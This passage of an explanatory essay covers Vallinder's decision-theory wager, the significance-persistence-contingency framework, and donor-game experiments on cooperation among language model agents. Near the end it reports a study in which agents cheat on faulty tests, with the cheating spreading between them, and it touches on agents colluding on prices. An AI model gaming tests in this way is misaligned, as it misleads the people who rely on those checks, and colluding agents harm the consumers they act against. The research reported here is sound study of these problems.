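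The authors reply that their scale sometimes favours CDT. Suppose the boxes contain money for charity, with $10,000 in A and possibly $20,000 in B. Your evil twin always decides as you do and faces the same problem with half the money, but he gives his winnings to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels out one of yours. The stakes are then $10,000 for CDT and only $4,800 for EDT. CDT would be ahead even without the twin, since EDT's stakes would then be $9,600, but the case does show that correlations can count against EDT. This may not answer the objection, because the authors also believe that such cases are very rare. In practice, an altruist would still end up following EDT in nearly every conflict between the theories.

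### Opposed agents and infinite worlds

Evil twins make decisions the way you do but have opposite values. There might also be anti-correlated agents, who tend to take two boxes when you take one. If anti-correlated agents were as common as people who decide as you do, the evidence from the two groups' choices would cancel out.

The authors give two replies. First, unless you have reason to think you are special, standard inductive reasoning suggests that more agents resemble you than do the opposite of what you do. Second, even if that is wrong, it would be a striking coincidence if the two groups were exactly equal in size. If anti-correlated agents were the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would be high enough that EDT would still determine the decision.

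The second reply is weaker than the first. EDT depends on the balance you should expect given your evidence, and you can be sure that the numbers are unequal without knowing which group is larger. Suppose you think either group is equally likely to outnumber the other by 1,000, and that the correlations are equally strong. Then, on balance, your choice gives you no evidence about how many doses other people get. The stakes are still the original 8.8 to 1, and you would need a credence of more than about 10% in EDT to take one box. So the wager depends on the inductive inference. This inference seems more secure for methods of reasoning than for values, since agents who reason alike can want very different things.

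If the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply, it may contain infinitely many exact copies of you facing the same decision. EDT would then appear to be indifferent between one dose for each copy and ten, because both come to the same infinite total.

To avoid this, the authors use a principle from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, which compares worlds over larger and larger regions of space and time centred on the agent. One world is better than another if, beyond a certain size, every such region contains more value in it. Frank Arntzenius adapted the principle to actions by replacing value with expected value. As the regions grow, the stakes for EDT increase without limit, while those for CDT stay the same. Any nonzero credence in EDT is then enough to favour the action it recommends, and the exact exchange rate between the two theories no longer matters.

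The result is similar to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost, and some people will take that as a reason to doubt this way of weighing theories. The authors discuss a different problem, which is that the regional principle can conflict with the Pareto principle. Pareto implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both, but moving people around without changing anyone's welfare can change which action the regional principle favours. However, Amanda Askell has shown that accepting Pareto, along with some other very plausible assumptions, makes many infinite worlds impossible to compare. The authors therefore claim only that people who want to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

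### Significance, persistence and contingency

The wager gives weight to distant people through correlation, whereas *What We Owe the Future* is about causing lasting change. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) formalizes the book's method for estimating how much such a change is worth.

They start with some feature of the world that contributes value, good or bad, and an event that affects it. The feature could be anything from a headache to the survival of civilisation. Let V be the total value it contributes if the event happens, and T how long it then lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The three factors are:

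- Significance = ΔV/ΔT, the average value per unit of time that the event adds.
- Persistence = T.
- Contingency = ΔT/T, the share of the feature's duration that is due to the event.

When they are multiplied together, ΔT and T cancel out and leave ΔV, the value that the event adds.

In the paper's example, a feature can contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It exists in all four periods if the event happens, but only in the second and third otherwise. The event therefore adds the first and fourth periods, worth 1 + 8 = 9. Significance is 9/2, persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2, and their product is the same value, 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9.

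Significance here is higher than the feature's average value per period, which is 3 without the event and 3.75 with it, because significance covers only the periods that the event adds. It therefore depends on what would otherwise have happened. If the feature would instead have existed in the first two periods without the event, the event would add the last two, worth 12 in total. Significance would then rise to 6, even though the world with the event is the same as before.

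This is awkward if significance is meant to describe how much a feature matters while it lasts. The definitions also work best when the event mainly makes a feature last longer. If the event improves the feature without changing its duration, ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. The authors therefore offer an alternative in which only contingency depends on the comparison.

| | Basic definition | Value in the example | Alternative definition | Value in the example |
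|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | ΔV/ΔT | 9/2 | V/T | 15/4 |
| Persistence | T | 4 | T | 4 |
| Contingency | ΔT/T | 1/2 | ΔV/V | 3/5 |
| Product | ΔV | 9 | ΔV | 9 |

The alternative can handle improvements. If a reform raises a feature's value from 2 to 3 units in each of four periods, significance is 3, persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/3, so the reform adds 4 units. But contingency becomes harder to estimate, because one must now judge how the event changes the feature's total value as well as how long it lasts. For small changes, one can add the percentage changes in significance and persistence, so an event that raises them by 1% and 2% adds about 3% to the total.

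Under uncertainty, multiplying average duration by average yearly value can give the wrong expected value. Suppose a new institution is equally likely to last one year with a value of 1 per year or ten years with a value of 10 per year, and would not exist otherwise. Its expected value is the average of 1 and 100, or 50.5, but multiplying the averages gives only 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25. MacAskill acknowledges the problem in the book's notes but says it isn't hugely important for his purposes. That is fair if the events he compares differ in value by factors of thousands or millions. For more careful work, the technical paper defines significance as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration, so multiplying significance by that change in duration gives the correct result.

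The framework also fits into a method that effective altruists already used for choosing between problems, which considers how important, tractable and neglected each problem is. Significance, persistence and contingency help to estimate importance, ideally by adding up the effects of progress on every feature that matters. The authors admit that it may often be hard to find features whose values can be added together, and they don't claim to settle which definitions to use.

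The technical paper attracted little discussion on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, where the *SPC framework* page shows no comments on its October 2022 announcement. In a 2023 review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher Michael Plant makes a more substantial criticism of how the book applies the framework, objecting that none of its historical examples convincingly meets all three criteria. MacAskill's main example is the campaign against slavery that began in the late eighteenth century. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) explains that he uses it as a case study of what collective moral action can achieve. Plant finds it hard to believe that slavery would never have ended without the early abolitionists, since in other rights movements many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. Even if they brought abolition forward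 by 300 years, he argues, that would be a magnificent achievement but no evidence that people can shape the next million years.

MacAskill's case depends less on how long abolition was likely to be delayed than on whether there was a real chance that it would never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a world without slavery lasts a million years, and that abolition would otherwise have come 300 years later. In the formula, contingency is then 300/1,000,000, or 0.0003. Multiplying this by persistence gives 300 years, and the result is the same however long the world without slavery lasts. But if there was also a 1% chance that, without the abolitionists, slavery would have continued for the whole million years, the expected gain rises to about 10,300 years, nearly all of it from that 1%. A probability that small is hard to estimate from historical evidence.

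## Experiments on cooperation among language model agents

In his 2024 fellowship project, Vallinder turned from how people should reason to how AI agents behave in groups. He and Hughes wanted to know whether language model agents could develop a norm of cooperation through cultural evolution. Unlike genetic variation, cultural variation can be guided, as Vallinder told Cognitive Revolution, and this matters for their results. Genetic mutation is random, but people who change a technique usually have some aim in mind.

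Vallinder and Hughes looked for a norm of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known to have helped others. Someone who gives to a stranger can then expect a different stranger to give to them later, as long as others learn of the gift. They argue that agents in everyday use will also undergo cultural evolution, because the agents' models and prompts differ, new agents learn from earlier ones, and users and companies keep those that do their job well.

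### The donor game

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. Every agent reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy. In each of 12 rounds the agents form pairs, and the donor in each pair gives up some number of units, and the recipient gets twice as many. Donors become recipients in the next round, and vice versa. The agents are told to finish with as many units as possible and that the better-performing half will survive. They aren't told how many rounds there are, so they can't plan to stop giving just before the end.

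The six most successful agents then enter the next generation. Six new agents join them, read the survivors' strategies and scores, and adapt those strategies to write their own. This continues for 10 generations. Receiving in the last round is an advantage, so Vallinder and Hughes ran each generation's game twice, making every agent a final recipient once, and selected the survivors by their average score.

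If donors always give everything, the six donors in the first round end up with nothing and the six recipients with 10 + 20 = 30 units each, an average of 15. From then on, the donors in each round hold all the wealth, so the average doubles in each of the remaining 11 rounds. The ceiling is therefore 15 × 2<sup>11</sup> = 30,720 units, which matches the figure Vallinder and Hughes give.

They also state that no agent meets the same partner twice, which would rule out direct reciprocity, where two agents repay each other. This can't be right, since each agent plays 12 rounds and has only 11 possible partners. The error probably makes little difference, because the prompt for each decision doesn't include the donor's own past encounters.

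Donors see what share the recipient gave in the previous round, and to whom. They also see what that earlier partner gave in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back. To see why the earlier rounds matter, suppose Ben refused to give to Carla. Under a simple rule called image scoring, any refusal damages Ben's reputation, and the next donor should refuse him. The rule protects a group against people who never give if qb > c, where c is the cost of a gift, b is its benefit to the recipient, and q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. If recipients get twice what donors give, q must be above 1/2.

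But perhaps Ben refused because Carla never gives to anyone. Image scoring then penalises him for enforcing the norm. While everybody cooperates, people who give to everyone do just as well as enforcers, so they can spread through the group. Once they have, people who never give can exploit them. A stable norm has to allow justified punishment, which means people can refuse someone with a bad reputation without harming their own. The next donor therefore needs to know whom Ben refused and how that person had behaved.

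### Results for three models from 2024

Vallinder and Hughes report five runs each for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. These 2024 models have newer successors, so the scores are not a guide to what current models would do. A run cost $10.21 with Claude and $6.90 with GPT-4o, but only $0.09 with Gemini.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
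|---|---|---|---|
| Average final holding, as Labenz summarised it | About 3,000 to 5,000 | A few hundred | Close to zero |
| Change in share given per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Encounters with punishment, where allowed | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |
| Effect of allowing punishment on holdings | Increase | Large decrease | Little change |

Gifts compound, so Claude's scores of only 10% to 16% of the ceiling understate how much its agents gave. If every donor gives a share f of their holdings, and a round's donors start with x units on average and its recipients with y, then the next round's donors start with y + 2fx and its recipients with (1 − f)x. When everyone starts with 10 units, 12 rounds of giving half produce an average of about 394 units, or 1.3% of the ceiling, while giving three quarters produces about 3,480. Claude's agents therefore behaved roughly like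 agents that give away three quarters of their holdings each time, and Gemini's like agents that give a little under half.

Results also varied a lot around the averages. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. In those runs the first generation gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a certain level of cooperation at the start. That is plausible, but even if the starting level made no difference, the two runs that started lowest would have a one in ten chance of being the two failures. Their statement that Claude "reliably" produces cooperative communities also seems too strong for three successes out of five. Cooperation rose and then collapsed in several Gemini runs, and it declined in all five GPT-4o runs. The overall pattern was the same when gifts were multiplied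 by 1.5 or 3.

In another version, donors could spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. Punishment can support cooperation in experiments with people, and more of the Claude runs improved when it was available. But Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about two to four cases across all five runs. If punishment helped at all, it must have worked mainly as a threat, and chance differences between runs could also explain the improvement. Gemini's agents punished so often that they became much poorer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar result in a public goods game, where the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine models. The falls were largest in the models that spent most on punishment.

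### What could explain the differences

One possible explanation is that Claude's agents began with larger gifts, although they weren't much more generous than Gemini's. Another is that their norms rewarded generosity. Vallinder and Hughes found that selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and in only two of GPT-4o's, but they describe the effect as quite weak.

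New agents may also have changed the advice in a consistent direction. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This would be guided variation, which could make cooperation rise or fall without selection. Vallinder and Hughes say that a proper test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population, which they left for future work. The control condition in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* removes selection to separate its effect from that of guided variation. But the agents in that study don't know the rules of their market and so can't plan around them, so the control can't settle what happened in the donor game.

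Vallinder described several informal tests to Cognitive Revolution. When he told the agents to cooperate, they did. Gentler hints, such as that others would cooperate in return, did surprisingly little to make GPT-4o more cooperative. He also gave each agent a score from 1 to 7 on each of the "big five" personality traits. When every agent had the same profile, one he expected to favour cooperation, GPT-4o became far more cooperative. But he never saw GPT-4o improve from one generation to the next, and he thought the same was true of Gemini.

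These tests weren't systematic, but they suggest that GPT-4o's low scores reflected its default behaviour more than an inability to cooperate. Instructions and personalities could increase giving but didn't produce the upward trend, which may depend on how a model revises the advice it inherits.

He also ran a mixed society that began with four agents of each model and gained two of each in every later generation. It did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone, and its scores declined a little over time. Vallinder thought the GPT-4o agents benefited from the others' generosity until the others adjusted. He hadn't tried adding one or two GPT-4o agents to an established Claude society, but he expected they would do badly because the Claude agents would stop giving to them.

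Hughes said in the same interview that he and Vallinder had checked whether Claude distinguished justified refusals from unjustified ones, and in preliminary experiments it didn't seem to. Its agents treated someone who had refused to give to a free rider about the same as a free rider. This fits a strategy that Vallinder and Hughes print in full, from the tenth generation of a Claude run. Apart from small adjustments, the donor gives a weighted average of the three donations in the chain, plus 19 percentage points. The recipient's own gift counts for 76%, their partner's for 19% and the one before that for 5%.

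If the recipient gave 30% last time and the other two gifts were both 80%, the donor gives 61%. If the recipient's partner had instead given nothing, the donor would give only about 46%. So this strategy punishes recipients more for giving little to a free rider than for giving little to someone generous, the reverse of justified punishment. For recipients who gave nothing, it uses a different formula that ignores what their partner did.

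But Claude cooperated less when donors could see only the recipient's last gift, and Gemini's improvement disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes mention that the longer chain may have helped by showing how generous the population generally was, and the strategy above makes that the more likely explanation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) also describes language models' use of reputational information as relatively rudimentary, and warns that they tend to be too forgiving to prevent exploitation in the long run.

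### Tests of newer models

At the time of the interview, Vallinder and Hughes were adding communication to the donor game. In one version the agents deliberated before writing their strategies, and in another the donor and recipient could argue about the gift. Vallinder doesn't appear to have published the results. Others have since studied related questions, but most of their designs differ too much for a direct comparison.

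GPT-4o's results depend heavily on the experiment's design. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma over 100 generations, and cooperation persisted throughout. Repeated play lets partners reward or punish each other directly, which the donor game was meant to prevent. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games where each player does better by being selfish. When the games were played once, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated. The newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, nearly always chose the selfish option.

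Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They measured average payoffs on a scale from 0%, if everyone is selfish, to 100%, if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners included | 23% |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
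| A mediator who can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Reputation, the mechanism closest to the donor game, was the least effective. The longer history had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but here it seemed to make things slightly worse, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. Cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% with repeated play, mediators and contracts. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation, and it changes the mix of models without letting new agents rewrite inherited strategies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation. It simulates cultural evolution over 2,000 generations, but the agents draw on a fixed stock of strategies that the models wrote beforehand.

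Reputation can work much better when agents talk about each other, one of the extensions Vallinder and Hughes proposed. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a donation game with no fixed end, in which recipients could send everyone a message praising or criticising the donor. Without messages, six of the eight models never gave. With them, the models gave between 60% and 100% of the time. A donor gives up c now but protects a reputation that brings in b in the next round. In theory, selfish players can therefore sustain cooperation in this game if γb ≥ c, where γ is the value of a unit next round relative to a unit now.

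Zhu and colleagues criticise the earlier donor game for giving agents central access to other agents' records and for having a fixed end. Purely selfish players who know when a game ends have no reason to give in the last round, and therefore none in any earlier round. The criticism is only partly fair, because the agents in the donor game didn't know when it would end. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, models trained to reason at length gave when it was in their interests and mostly refused when it wasn't, while some ordinary chat models gave even when it was against their interests. These results complicate the idea that more giving is a sign of a better model.

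Harmful behaviour can spread among agents too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

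One of Vaid's experiments resembles the step between generations in the donor game, where new agents inherit only text. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't seen one. Cheating spread much less when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, where the figures were 39% and 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. This result shouldn't be connected with Claude's success in the donor game, since passing a faulty test takes nothing from another agent. The ranking for cheating also varies between studies. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. None of these studies repeats the donor game with newer models, so they don't show whether the 2024 ranking of Claude, Gemini and GPT still holds.

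### Vallinder's views on AI agents

Vallinder doesn't think AI agents should always cooperate. He told Cognitive Revolution that agents representing different people or organisations should be able to reach mutually beneficial outcomes, but shouldn't collude on prices. He and Hughes end the paper with the open question of how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits society and refuse when it doesn't.

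When asked how developers should design their systems, Vallinder said he had no grand vision. He thought the best way to create trust is to build an environment where others really are trustworthy, and that this will require "certain standards or regulations" for how agents interact. He didn't say what the rules should contain or who should enforce them. He has been more definite about the need for research. In his Foresight Institute talk, he called for more extensive benchmarks and evaluations, and in February 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that much work remained to develop tests for cooperation.

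Hughes also wants more evaluations, but in the interview he emphasized learning from experience. He argued that companies should release systems, watch their effects on society and correct mistakes, because many problems will be hard to foresee. He also doubted that a general instruction to cooperate would be enough, since what counts as cooperative varies between situations.

The results from Tewolde and colleagues give some support to Vallinder's suggestion about standards, because the same models behaved very differently under different rules. But the rules that worked best could enable bad cooperation as easily as good. For example, a binding contract could help two companies' agents share a congested road or keep prices high.
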